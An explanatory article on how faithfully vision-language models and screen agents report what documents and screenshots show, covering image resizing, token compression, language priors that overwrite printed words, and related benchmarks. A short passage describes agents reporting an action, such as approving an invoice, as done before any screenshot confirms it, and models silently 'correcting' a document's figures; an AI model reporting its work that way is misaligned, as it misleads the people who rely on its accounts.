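# Faithfulness of vision-language agents to visual evidence in documents and interfaces

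## What it means for an answer to be faithful to an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to transcribe scanned letters, extract amounts from invoices, and answer questions about contracts, charts and screenshots. Developers also use them to build agents, in which the model picks an action such as a click, receives the result, and then picks the next action. All of these uses depend on the model's output being faithful to the images. A claim is faithful when the visual evidence supports it and the model derived it from that evidence. Visual evidence means whatever is visible in the images that the model received or obtained during the task.

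Whether an answer is true is separate from whether it is faithful to the image. A model can give the right invoice total by reading it or by guessing a likely amount. Someone who checks only the amount can't tell which happened, and may find out only when a later guess is wrong.

### How a VLM turns an image into text

Most current VLMs combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). The language model is the kind used in text chatbots. It takes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each representing a short piece of text called a token, and predicts the next token. The encoder and connector turn an image into vectors that can go in the same sequence.

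*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes how a vision-language model processes an image. The model cuts the image into small patches, and the encoder produces a vector for each one. Each vector also carries some information about the patch's surroundings, because the encoder can draw on every other patch when producing it. The connector, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls a projector, then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. Some connectors also merge neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence. The model then joins the visual vectors to the vectors for the user's question, and the language model writes its response from the combined sequence.

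It writes one token at a time. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, express the basic case as

x_t ~ P( · | x_<t, v, Q)

Each new token x_t comes from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far (x_<t), the visual features v and the question Q. The model computes v once and does not change it afterwards.

This formula explains a good deal about unfaithful answers. A single distribution combines what the encoder extracted from the picture with the model's language prior, which is its expectation, learned from text, of which words or numbers are likely. A reader can't tell from the finished sentence which digits came from the picture and which from the prior. The model also produces a distribution even when the picture is unclear. If a digit is blurred, the model still assigns a probability to each of the ten digits, and unless training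 has taught it to write that the digit is illegible, it will probably write one of them.

### Transcription by pipeline and by VLM

Optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of text in an image into machine-readable characters, is much older than VLMs. A traditional OCR system for whole documents uses several specialised models. *MDPBench* (2026) describes the usual order: the system detects the layout of the page, finds and recognises each element (a text block, a table, a formula), merges the results and reconstructs the reading order. Simple rules connect the stages, such as cropping and straightening a block before recognition. The weakness of this design is that errors in one stage affect later stages. If the layout model draws the box around a table one column too narrow, the recognition model never receives the missing column. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) calls this an irreversible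 loss of visual context.

A VLM can instead transcribe the whole page in one pass, often as Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables. Neither approach has displaced the other. In July 2026 pipelines held the top three places on OmniDocBench v1.6, a leaderboard for document parsing, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a single model intended to overtake them. The two designs have also started to merge in hybrids, described in *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), that keep the detection model but use one model with a language-model decoder for all recognition. A system called a pipeline may therefore have a language prior of its own.

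Conventional OCR and VLMs typically make different errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) lists broken word boundaries, substituted characters and scrambled columns for conventional OCR, and hallucination and added commentary for VLMs. A reader can see that "$l,2S0" in a transcript is wrong, but would have no reason to suspect a misread "$1,750". Conventional OCR can also swap one digit for another, but a model trained to write plausible text is especially likely to make errors that look like good data.

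### What an agent adds

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide, describes the basic loop of a screen agent. The model receives a screenshot and returns actions such as clicking, typing or scrolling. A surrounding program carries them out and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. The full record is the trajectory, which *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, writes as

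τ = (o_1, a_1, …, o_T, a_T)

where o_t is what the agent observes at step t and a_t is the action it takes. The observations are partial. A screenshot shows neither the rows below the visible part of a table nor whether the application has saved a form. Some agents also receive text about the screen, such as an OCR transcript or the list of labelled elements that a browser makes available to screen readers, as *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes.

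Agents can also look at an image again. Su and colleagues contrast models that encode an image once with models that work on images by cropping, enlarging or marking them. The model issues a tool call, a program executes it, and the output, such as a cropped image or a transcript, is added to the model's context. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes a zoom action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution, because small text may be illegible in a screenshot that the program has scaled down.

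An agent gathers visual evidence as it works, so whether a claim is supported depends on what the agent had seen when it made the claim. A total that the agent states at step 3 cannot rest on a crop it obtains at step 5. The same holds for claims about the agent's own actions. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. If an agent clicks "Approve" and reports that the invoice is approved before any screenshot confirms it, the report lacks support, even if the click worked.

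### Correctness, hallucination and two senses of "faithful"

An answer is correct if it matches the true answer to the question. For documents, a hallucination is a claim presented as read or seen that the visual evidence does not support. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an output as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that cannot be derived from the input. The claim need not contradict the image. If an invoice states no payment terms and a model reports "payable within 30 days", that is a hallucination, even if the supplier does expect payment within 30 days.

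Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, use "hallucination" for both faithfulness errors, which conflict with the input, and factuality errors, which conflict with established knowledge about the world. These two standards can conflict when a document contains a mistake. Suppose the lines of an invoice add up to $1,350 but the printed total is $1,250. A faithful transcript gives $1,250. A model that writes $1,350 without comment may have corrected the supplier's arithmetic, but it has misreported the document, and anyone who needs to query the invoice can no longer see the error. The better output gives the printed figure and points out the discrepancy.

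"Faithful" has two meanings. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, call a reasoning step perceptually faithful if the input supports it, and an explanation behaviourally faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its output. They focus on the perceptual sense, partly because one can check a step against the image, whereas the model's internal process is largely inaccessible. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require both kinds of faithfulness from text systems that retrieve and cite documents. They call a citation faithful only if the system had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced it. If a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees, its citation is correct but "right for the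 wrong reason". *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), on an agent for sustainable finance, adopts the same conditions under the names existence, support and causality.

The stricter definition also suits images, because if support were enough, a lucky guess would count as a reading of the image. But causal influence is much harder to establish than support, and a checker who has only the image and the answer can establish support at most.

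### One invoice, three questions

Suppose an agent has to say whether an invoice is below an approval limit of $5,000, and the printed total is $1,250. Its answer is faithful if the total was visible to the agent, the agent read it correctly, and the agent based its answer on it.

Whether the necessary evidence is visible depends on what the user wants to know. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) defines answerability as whether the image provides enough evidence to answer the question. If a stamp covers the last two digits of the total, the exact amount is unknown, but it lies between $1,200 and $1,299, so the invoice is certainly below the limit. If the stamp covers the first digit instead, the total could be $1,250 or $9,250, and the image does not provide enough evidence to answer the approval question.

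An agent can misread an image and still answer correctly, so the error can go unnoticed. If the total is $1,250 and the limit is $5,000, an agent that reads $1,750 still correctly answers "below the limit", while an agent that reads $7,250 wrongly answers "above the limit". Of the 36 ways to misread one digit of $1,250, only five (a leading 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9) put the total over $5,000. Checking only the final answer would miss the other 31.

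A model may read an image correctly without basing its answer on what it read. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses the term "perception–reasoning disconnect" for cases in which a model perceives the evidence correctly but then drops it, distorts it or lets a language prior override it. For example, an agent might correctly transcribe an invoice total of $1,250 but answer "below the limit" because such invoices usually are. The agent's written reasoning is not enough to rule this out. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that a model can go straight from its internal representation to an answer and produce the reasoning afterwards as a justification. Changing the image is a better test. If the total on the same invoice were changed to $6,250 and the agent still answered "below the limit", its answer would not be based on the total.

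With reliance set aside for the moment, answer and evidence combine in four ways:

| | The image supports the reading | The image does not support the reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Reads $1,250, answers "below the limit" | Reads $1,750, answers "below the limit" |
| **Wrong answer** | Reads $1,250, answers "above the limit" | Reads $7,250, answers "above the limit" |

The agent that reads $1,750 passes any test that scores only the answer, but if the same reading goes on to the payment system, the company overpays by $500. The agent that reads $1,250 and answers "above the limit" has read the document correctly but made an error in the comparison. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, treat such an inference error as a hallucination too, at the level of reasoning instead of perception. Uppaal and colleagues apply the label "faithful" or "unfaithful" only to steps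 that claim to report what is in the image. Their usage is more practical for documents because the two errors have different remedies. A second look at the invoice can correct a misread digit, but it doesn't help an agent that believes 1,250 is more than 5,000. Evaluators who want to distinguish these cases need one score for the task and another for whether the image supports what the agent reports seeing.

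### Abstention

When the evidence is missing, the faithful response is to abstain by saying that something cannot be read or answered instead of guessing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial forms, such as declining to answer but then guessing anyway. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, counts a hedged response as an answer if it still commits to one. By that rule, "the total is hard to make out but appears to be $1,750" is an answer. This seems right for documents, because the next program to process the response will probably keep the number and discard the hedge.

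A system that abstained on every page would never hallucinate, but it would be useless, so an evaluation has to include legible pages as well as illegible ones. Unlike a model given a single fixed image, an agent can also act to see more. If the total is below the visible part of the window, the agent should scroll before abstaining.

### Scores, judges and rewards

The standard measure of a transcript starts from edit distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the transcript into the true text. The character error rate (CER) divides that number by the length of the true text:

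CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of characters in the true text.

The line "Total: $1,250" has 13 characters, including the space. The transcript "Total: $1,750" needs one substitution, so its CER is 1/13, or about 7.7 percent. "Total: $7,250" has the same CER, although only this error reverses the approval decision. "Total $1250" lacks the colon and the comma, which would not mislead a reader, but it needs two insertions and has a CER of 15.4 percent. CER can also exceed 100 percent. If a VLM transcribes the line perfectly but puts "Here is the text of the image: " in front of it, the output needs 31 deletions, for a CER of 238 percent.

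CER requires a true text to compare against, which many questions about support don't have. For these, evaluators often use a judge model, which scores another model's output, for instance by deciding whether a response abstained or whether each statement in it matches the image. Both kinds of score can also be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the agent that reads $1,750 gets the same reward as the agent that reads $1,250.

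## How an image becomes text and where detail is lost

A model that reads $1,250 as $1,750 may not have received enough detail to tell a 2 from a 7. Detail can be lost at several steps before the language model writes anything, and later steps cannot recover it. First, software shrinks the image to a permitted size. More detail can disappear when the encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, called a visual token, and when a model merges neighbouring tokens.

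### How many pixels a digit keeps

Services limit image size because every visual token costs computation. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, counts one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels. An image w pixels wide and h pixels high therefore costs

⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉ tokens

where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while older Claude models accept up to 1,568 of each. If an image exceeds either limit, Claude works from a smaller copy. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code that computes the size of that copy.

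An A4 invoice scanned at 300 dots per inch produces an image of 2,480 × 3,508 pixels. A digit in ten-point type is roughly 1.8 mm wide and 2.5 mm high, or 21 × 29 pixels. According to Anthropic's code, a current Claude model receives the page at 1,623 × 2,296 pixels, which reduces the digit to about 14 × 19. On an older model, the digit is about 8 × 11 pixels, with strokes roughly one pixel thick.

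According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Its "high" setting allows 2,500 patches. Its "original" setting leaves a page like this one at full size, and the default uses the same sizing. The table applies both companies' rules to the same scan.

| Model and setting | Page after resizing (pixels) | Patches | Digit (pixels) | Share of one patch that the digit fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
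| Claude, older models | 924 × 1,307 | 1,551 | 8 × 11 | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,334 × 1,888 | 2,478 | 11 × 16 | 17% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,623 × 2,296 | 4,756 | 14 × 19 | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 2,480 × 3,508 | 8,580 | 21 × 29 | 59% |

A digit is smaller than a patch in every row, but the patch grid doesn't line up with the characters, so a digit can straddle as many as four patches. If the text fell on the grid at random, only about one in six digits measuring 14 × 19 pixels would lie entirely within one patch, and the encoder would have to combine the pieces of the others. On an older Claude model, a patch is also taller than the usual distance between two lines of ten-point type, so most patches contain parts of two lines. Six-point type has the same problem on a current Claude model, where it ends up about as small as ten-point type on an older one.

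Claude's computer-use interface rejects oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them, so the developer's program must shrink them first. For a current model, the program would reduce a 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot to 2,576 × 1,449 pixels.

### Packing a page into a few tokens

Merging tokens saves more computation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has taken it unusually far. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) asked whether a language model could hold long texts in fewer tokens as images than as text. Their encoder divides a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches. A first network compares patches within small windows, a compressor reduces the number of tokens sixteenfold to 256, and a second network relates these tokens across the whole page. A language model then writes out the text.

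The smallest setting, Tiny, shrinks the page to 512 × 512 pixels and encodes it as 64 tokens. On an A4 page, each token then covers 26 × 37 mm, enough for almost nine lines of ten-point type, and a digit is about four pixels high.

Wei and colleagues measure compression as the number of text tokens on a page divided by the number of visual tokens. On 100 English pages, precision was about 97 percent at ratios below 10 and about 60 percent near 20, although the most compressed group contained only four pages. They suggest that more complex layouts and blurred text cause the decline. Newspapers, which have 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens per page, had the worst results. Their edit distance, where 0 is perfect, was 0.94 in Tiny mode and 0.12 when the model read each page as tiles plus an overview.

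Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, found two kinds of failure by giving DeepSeek-OCR images with more and more text. The model transcribed short texts almost perfectly. Beyond a certain length, it transcribed some pages well and others of the same length badly. Past a second threshold, it failed on every page. In the middle range, shifting the image a few pixels relative to the patch grid brought the edit distance below 0.05 for nearly every bad page. The information in those pages had survived, but the grid had cut the characters in awkward places. Shifting the image did not help with pages past the second threshold.

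Small characters don't explain that final collapse. Zhuang and colleagues pasted texts of under 5,000 and over 15,000 characters onto canvases of equal size, so that the letters were equally small after resizing, and the model still failed on the long texts. They conclude that a fixed number of tokens can encode only a limited amount of text. This is plausible, but a longer page also needs a longer transcript, which gives the model more chances to lose its place.

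They summarise a page's difficulty as

Z = w₀ + 2.91 log V + 5.53 log G

where G is the number of characters per visual token, V is the number of text lines per patch height, and w₀ depends on the resolution. The probability of collapse rises with Z along an S-shaped curve. By their estimate the unstable range spans a factor of about 2.2 in text length. A page with little more than twice the text of one that the model reads almost perfectly can therefore defeat it completely.

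### Removing the language cues

Zhuang and colleagues shuffled blocks of text so that the model could not rely on context, but in their main test novel each block was a quarter of a chapter, and the sentences inside it stayed intact. Liang, Ying and colleagues removed far more context in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026). They took the text of 112 English pages from the benchmark DeepSeek had used and rendered it as clean images, then made altered versions. In one they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others they swapped or shuffled the letters inside 5 or 10 percent of the words. The most extreme version consisted entirely of "words" of two to ten random letters in mixed case.

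| DeepSeek-OCR's precision on | Tiny (64 tokens) | Small (100 tokens) | Base (256 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words substituted | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The fall "from approximately 90% to 20%" applies only to Tiny mode. Liang and colleagues also conclude that language priors inflate accuracy by 60 to 80 percent under compression. That range fits Tiny mode, where random text lowers accuracy by 68 points, or 77 percent of the original score. But the relative drop is 56 percent in Small mode and 37 percent in Base mode.

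These shares probably overstate how much of an ordinary page the model guesses. A random letter in mixed case carries about 5.7 bits of information (log₂ 52), several times as much as a letter of ordinary English in context. The same 64 tokens must therefore hold more information for a page of random letters, and any system that saves space by relying on the regularity of English will do worse on it. Amounts and account numbers on an invoice are among the least predictable text on the page, so accuracy on ordinary prose may be a poor guide to accuracy on them. Liang and colleagues did not test dense tables or formulas extensively.

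The random pages were legible, since PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline, scored 89.5 percent on them, compared with 94.4 percent on the original text. A large drop doesn't require heavy compression. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general-purpose VLM that can use thousands of visual tokens on a page, fell from 98.1 to 46.9 percent. MonkeyOCR 3B fell only to 80.0 percent. Liang and colleagues class it as an end-to-end model, but DeepSeek's papers list it among the pipelines, which would fit the pattern better. MinerU, another pipeline, scored below 10 percent even on the original text because its layout detector drew a single box around the whole page.

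Two other results in the study are weaker evidence about vision. DeepSeek-OCR stopped producing anything useful at about 8,500 text tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes. Wei and colleagues had trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which could explain why modes with such different numbers of visual tokens failed at the same point. The training length can't be the only problem, though, because in Base mode the model was already inventing text at 3,000 tokens. DeepSeek-OCR also answered only about 20 percent of multiple-choice questions about the pages correctly. But its language model answered just 27.7 percent correctly when given the true text, and DeepSeek had not trained the model as a chatbot.

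In DeepSeek's next paper, *DeepSeek-OCR 2*, from the same month, Wei, Sun and Li (2026) replace part of the encoder with a small language model that reorders the visual tokens, and allow 256 to 1,120 tokens per page. They do not address the study or test random text. The overall score on the OmniDocBench v1.5 benchmark rose from 87.4 to 91.1 percent, but the edit distance for newspaper text got slightly worse, from 0.131 to 0.139. They give the limit on visual tokens as one likely reason. Images from real users have no true transcript, so for these they mainly track how often the output repeats itself, a measure that can't detect a fluent misreading.

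Later work supports the broader finding about language priors. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. All five VLMs they tested departed further from the displayed text than either of two conventional systems did. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) extends this kind of test to 15 models, including DeepSeek-OCR 2.

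### The attention heads that carry text to the output

In the language model, attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. To transcribe a word from an image, some heads must bring information from the visual tokens to the position where the model is about to write. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for these heads in four VLMs. They placed random English words on photographs, asked each model to transcribe the word, and measured how strongly each head's output favoured the correct answer. Disabling the top-scoring 10 percent of heads, by replacing their outputs with an average, left the models unable to do the task. Disabling the same number of random heads from the late layers did less damage.

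These heads are not specialised for reading. When Feucht and colleagues redirected them to the part of a photograph showing a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". An earlier paper, *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025), proposed that OCR heads operate independently of the heads that copy text from elsewhere in the prompt. But *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, and that OCR training mostly changes the strength of existing heads. These results suggest that a model specialised for OCR still reads using general mechanisms for putting content into words.

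Models also differ in how they process text in images. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on images with and without their text. Intervening on this difference had the greatest effect about halfway through the layers of Qwen3-VL, but within the first quarter of the layers in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5.

Disabling heads provides good evidence that they are necessary for transcribing a word, but much weaker evidence about documents. Feucht and colleagues used only words that the model represents as a single token, whereas an account number usually takes several tokens in the right order. They chose photographic backgrounds because the models read words on blank backgrounds poorly, but most documents have blank backgrounds. They also didn't test damaged or ambiguous text. Users therefore can't yet tell from activity in these heads whether a particular digit came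 from the page. A head could faithfully pass on a 7 from visual tokens that had already lost the difference between a 2 and a 7.

### What a higher resolution can repair

Detail lost when the service shrinks an image is the easiest to recover, because the original file still contains it. A crop of 1,000 × 600 pixels around the invoice total uses 792 tokens on Claude and is within the limits of both old and new models, so the digit keeps its full 21 × 29 pixels. Zoom tools for agents rely on this. The crop has to include the right region and enough of its surroundings to show, for example, whether "$1,250" is the total or the subtotal. Anthropic advises against cutting away important context just to enlarge the text.

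A zoom can also help when tokens are overcrowded or the patch grid cuts characters badly, because it gives each character more tokens and changes its position on the grid. But it doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In their experiment with shifted images, Zhuang and colleagues picked the best of many transcripts by comparing each with the true text, which a user does not have. If two readings of the same amount disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

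Enlarging a poor scan adds pixels but no detail. Tripling the image's width and height brings the invoice digit from about 7 × 10 pixels at 100 dots per inch back to 21 × 29. This may still improve the reading, and OpenAI recommends enlarging small text, presumably because the strokes then cover more patches. But if the scanner, heavy JPEG compression or a stamp has removed the stroke that distinguishes two digits, the user needs a better scan or another copy of the document.

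More visual detail also reduces the influence of the language prior but doesn't remove it. In Liang and colleagues' test, absurd words lowered DeepSeek-OCR's score by 11 points in Tiny mode and by less than one in Base mode, but Base mode still got more than a third of the random text wrong. A model can therefore replace a printed word with a more likely one even when the print is clear.

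## When models write the expected word instead of the printed one

A VLM can replace a clearly printed word when the language prior outweighs the image. Suppose a contract contains the clause "The supplier shall now be liable for delays". The model has written "The supplier shall", and the next word could be "now" or "not". An ideal reader would weigh them by Bayes' rule:

P(now | image, text) / P(not | image, text) = [P(image | now) / P(image | not)] × [P(now | text) / P(not | text)]

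The first factor measures how much better the pixels fit "now" than "not". The second is the language prior. If the print is clear, the pixels might fit "now" 50 times better. But "shall not be liable" is a stock phrase, so the prior might favour "not" by 200 to 1. Multiplying the two factors gives odds of "now" to "not" of 50/200, or 1 to 4. If these are the only two candidates, "not" has a probability of 80 percent. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore write "not" every time, which reads naturally but reverses the meaning of the clause.

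Sharper visual evidence can change the result. If the pixels fit "now" 2,000 times better than "not", the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of "now". The prior can also prevent a misreading. Suppose the printed word in another contract is "not", but a smudge makes the pixels fit "now" twice as well. The odds of "now" against "not" are then 2 to 200, and the model correctly writes "not" with 99 percent probability.

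A real VLM doesn't store the two factors as separate numbers, so the formula describes how they compete but not how the model works internally. They also compete again at every token. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each token right will get an entire eight-token code right only about 66 percent of the time.

### Altered words on clean pages

Researchers detect this behaviour by printing unexpected text. For the July 2026 version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Gwang Gook Lee and colleagues at Amazon made 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took text from the web, altered some of the words and rendered the result as a clean page. They then compared each model's transcript with the altered text, so restoring an original word counted as an error.

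They altered English words of four or more letters in three ways. Scrambling moves the inner letters, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Look-alike substitution gives "stsndord", and random substitution gives "xkpmewqi". Each version changes about 5 percent of the characters on a page, which in English affects 4 to 8 percent of the words. They asked the general-purpose VLMs to extract the text, without mentioning errors.

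The main measure is the word error rate (WER), which works like CER but counts words. The table shows results for nine of the 15 systems on English pages. The last three columns give the increase in WER over the original text, in percentage points.

| System | Type | WER, original text | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
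| docTR | Conventional OCR | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | OCR-specialised VLM | 3.04% | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
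| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

The Amazon researchers conclude that conventional OCR is the most faithful, followed by OCR-specialised VLMs and then general ones, and they attribute this order to the strength of the language prior. The order roughly holds for the English averages, but a system's type is a poor guide to how faithful a particular product is. Gemini 3 Flash is as robust as Tesseract, and olmOCR does worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

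The paper's own figures don't support its further claim that the order is the same in all three languages. On Korean pages with random substitutions, Tesseract's WER rose by 3.6 points, the largest increase of the 14 systems tested, though it already got 40 percent of the words wrong on the original pages. On Chinese pages, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered text than on the original. Larger models also don't necessarily rewrite more. Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters all lost about 1.5 points on scrambled English.

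Only some of these errors are rewriting. When olmOCR got a scrambled word wrong, it wrote the original word 59 percent of the time. The figure was 46 percent for InternVL3.5, 31 percent for Qwen3-VL, and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and both conventional systems. These are shares of the errors, although the paper's text treats them as shares of all scrambled words. Since olmOCR misread 4.8 percent of the scrambled words, it rewrote about 2.8 percent of all scrambled words as the originals.

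Most of the extra errors fall on unaltered words. By the paper's averages, a scrambled English page has about 44 scrambled words and 555 unaltered ones. Qwen3-VL-4B got about two of the scrambled words and 16 of the unaltered ones wrong, compared with two or three errors on the whole original page. The researchers suspect that both kinds of error share a cause, because models that rewrite more also tend to make more errors on the surrounding text. But the count includes omitted words, so skipping a long passage on a few pages could also raise it. The WER increases are therefore better evidence that scrambled words make a model less accurate than of how often it "corrects" them.

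The shorter, earlier version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* covers seven systems and 1,706 English documents from scientific papers and software pages. It alters a larger share of the words in the papers, about 12 percent, and scores each transcript by F1, which combines the share of output words that are right with the share of true words found. Qwen3-VL-4B's score dropped the most, by 14.2 points on look-alike changes. DeepSeek-OCR 2 lost up to 8.7 points and Tesseract at most 0.8.

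The percentages in that version's word-level table are also shares of errors. When Qwen3-VL-235B misread a look-alike word in a paper, it wrote the original word 80 percent of the time. With random letters, which leave nothing recognisable to restore, the figure was below 1 percent. But Tesseract also wrote the original in about 15 percent of its look-alike errors. An "o" printed in place of an "a" can look like an "a", so some apparent rewriting is ordinary misreading. Scrambled words give cleaner evidence. In the papers, Tesseract never restored one, whereas Qwen3-VL-235B restored the original in 69 percent of its errors on scrambled words.

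### One changed letter in a word

A smaller change can be harder to copy. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a one-billion-parameter OCR model, introduces CHAOS-Bench, a test that uses pages from academic papers. Its makers change one character in two or three words per page and discard any change that produces another dictionary word. Each page's score is the percentage of its altered words that the transcript reproduces as printed, and the final score is the average over pages.

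The first scores ranged from 3.0 for dots.ocr to 14.2 for HunyuanOCR-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the best score to 17.9 in *MonkeyOCRv2*, but their model still lost more than four in five altered words. They trained their image encoder to reproduce the pixels of a page as well as to support transcription, so that it would keep the details of each stroke. This training raised their smaller model's score from 12.1 to 14.7.

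These scores are hard to reconcile with the Amazon results. MinerU2.5-Pro misread fewer than 2 percent of the altered English words in the Amazon test but lost about 94 percent on CHAOS-Bench. One likely reason is that CHAOS-Bench changes a single letter, which leaves an obvious word to restore, whereas the Amazon researchers changed about four letters in each look-alike word. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither set of CHAOS-Bench scores includes a conventional OCR system, whose results would help show how legible the changed letters are.

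CHAOS-Bench excludes changes that produce real words, so it can't detect an error like "not" for "now". In a contract, these errors are more dangerous because a spellchecker would accept both versions.

### When the scene suggests the word

In a photograph, the surroundings can also suggest what a sign should say. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) use "semantic hallucination" for an answer that makes sense as language but doesn't match the visible text. When they edited "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", models still gave the original words. Their benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, tests whether models can extract text or answer questions about it. It has 1,730 samples from public image collections, with an emphasis on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Many of the images have low contrast or partly hidden text, so a wrong answer may reflect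 poor visibility rather than a strong prior.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, separate the two more carefully. They generated 781 images in which a misspelt word appears in a scene that suggests the correct spelling, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They kept only images whose misspelling was readable in a crop without the scene. All 15 models they tested sometimes gave the conventional spelling, from 8 percent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 59 percent for InternVL3-38B. The average was 26 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 percent and GPT-5.5 at 19 percent. Rates on ordinary signs would be lower, because these images were all designed to mislead.

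To test whether the scene was responsible, Cheng and colleagues covered everything around the word with grey and left the word's pixels unchanged. GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 30 to 11 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 12 to 3 percent. The scene therefore caused much of the rewriting, and the spelling alone triggered some of the rest. But removing the surroundings doesn't always help. In a separate set of 150 words, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct rewrote 17 percent in a scene that suggested the conventional word, 7 percent in a scene that presented the string as an identifier, and 37 percent on a plain grey background.

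Extra reasoning can make models replace printed words more often. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, rewrote 38 percent of the words, compared with 19 percent for the standard version. The 32B models showed a similar gap, but the 235B models did not. In one case the 8B model correctly repeated the printed "uher" in its reasoning, then questioned it and answered "usher".

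### Where the conflict is settled inside the model

The Amazon researchers examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer to find where knowledge of usual spellings overrides perception. They highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked the model to read it. The model copied 69 percent of the scrambled words exactly and replaced 4.9 percent with the originals. The replacement rate was 6.0 percent for look-alike words and zero for random ones.

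They then compared the model's internal vectors for the original and altered versions of each page, at the last position of the prompt. The vectors were almost identical through layer 12 of 36 and diverged from about layer 16 onward. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the final-layer vectors were most similar.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* concludes that this similarity determines whether the model rewrites, but the causation could run the other way. The model produces its first output token from the final vector at that position, so if it is about to write "problem" for both "problem" and "prbolem", the two vectors will be similar. The model also attended more to altered words than to originals in some early and late layers, which suggests that it doesn't simply overlook the change, though attention doesn't show how the model uses the information.

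The same experiment found no rewriting of scrambled words with eight or more letters. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting instead rose with word length, from 14 percent for words of four or five letters to 45 percent for words of ten or more. The results probably differ because scrambling disturbs more letters in a longer word, whereas most of Cheng and colleagues' misspellings are small edits that leave a longer word easier to recognise. The Amazon result is also based on only 20 rewritten words.

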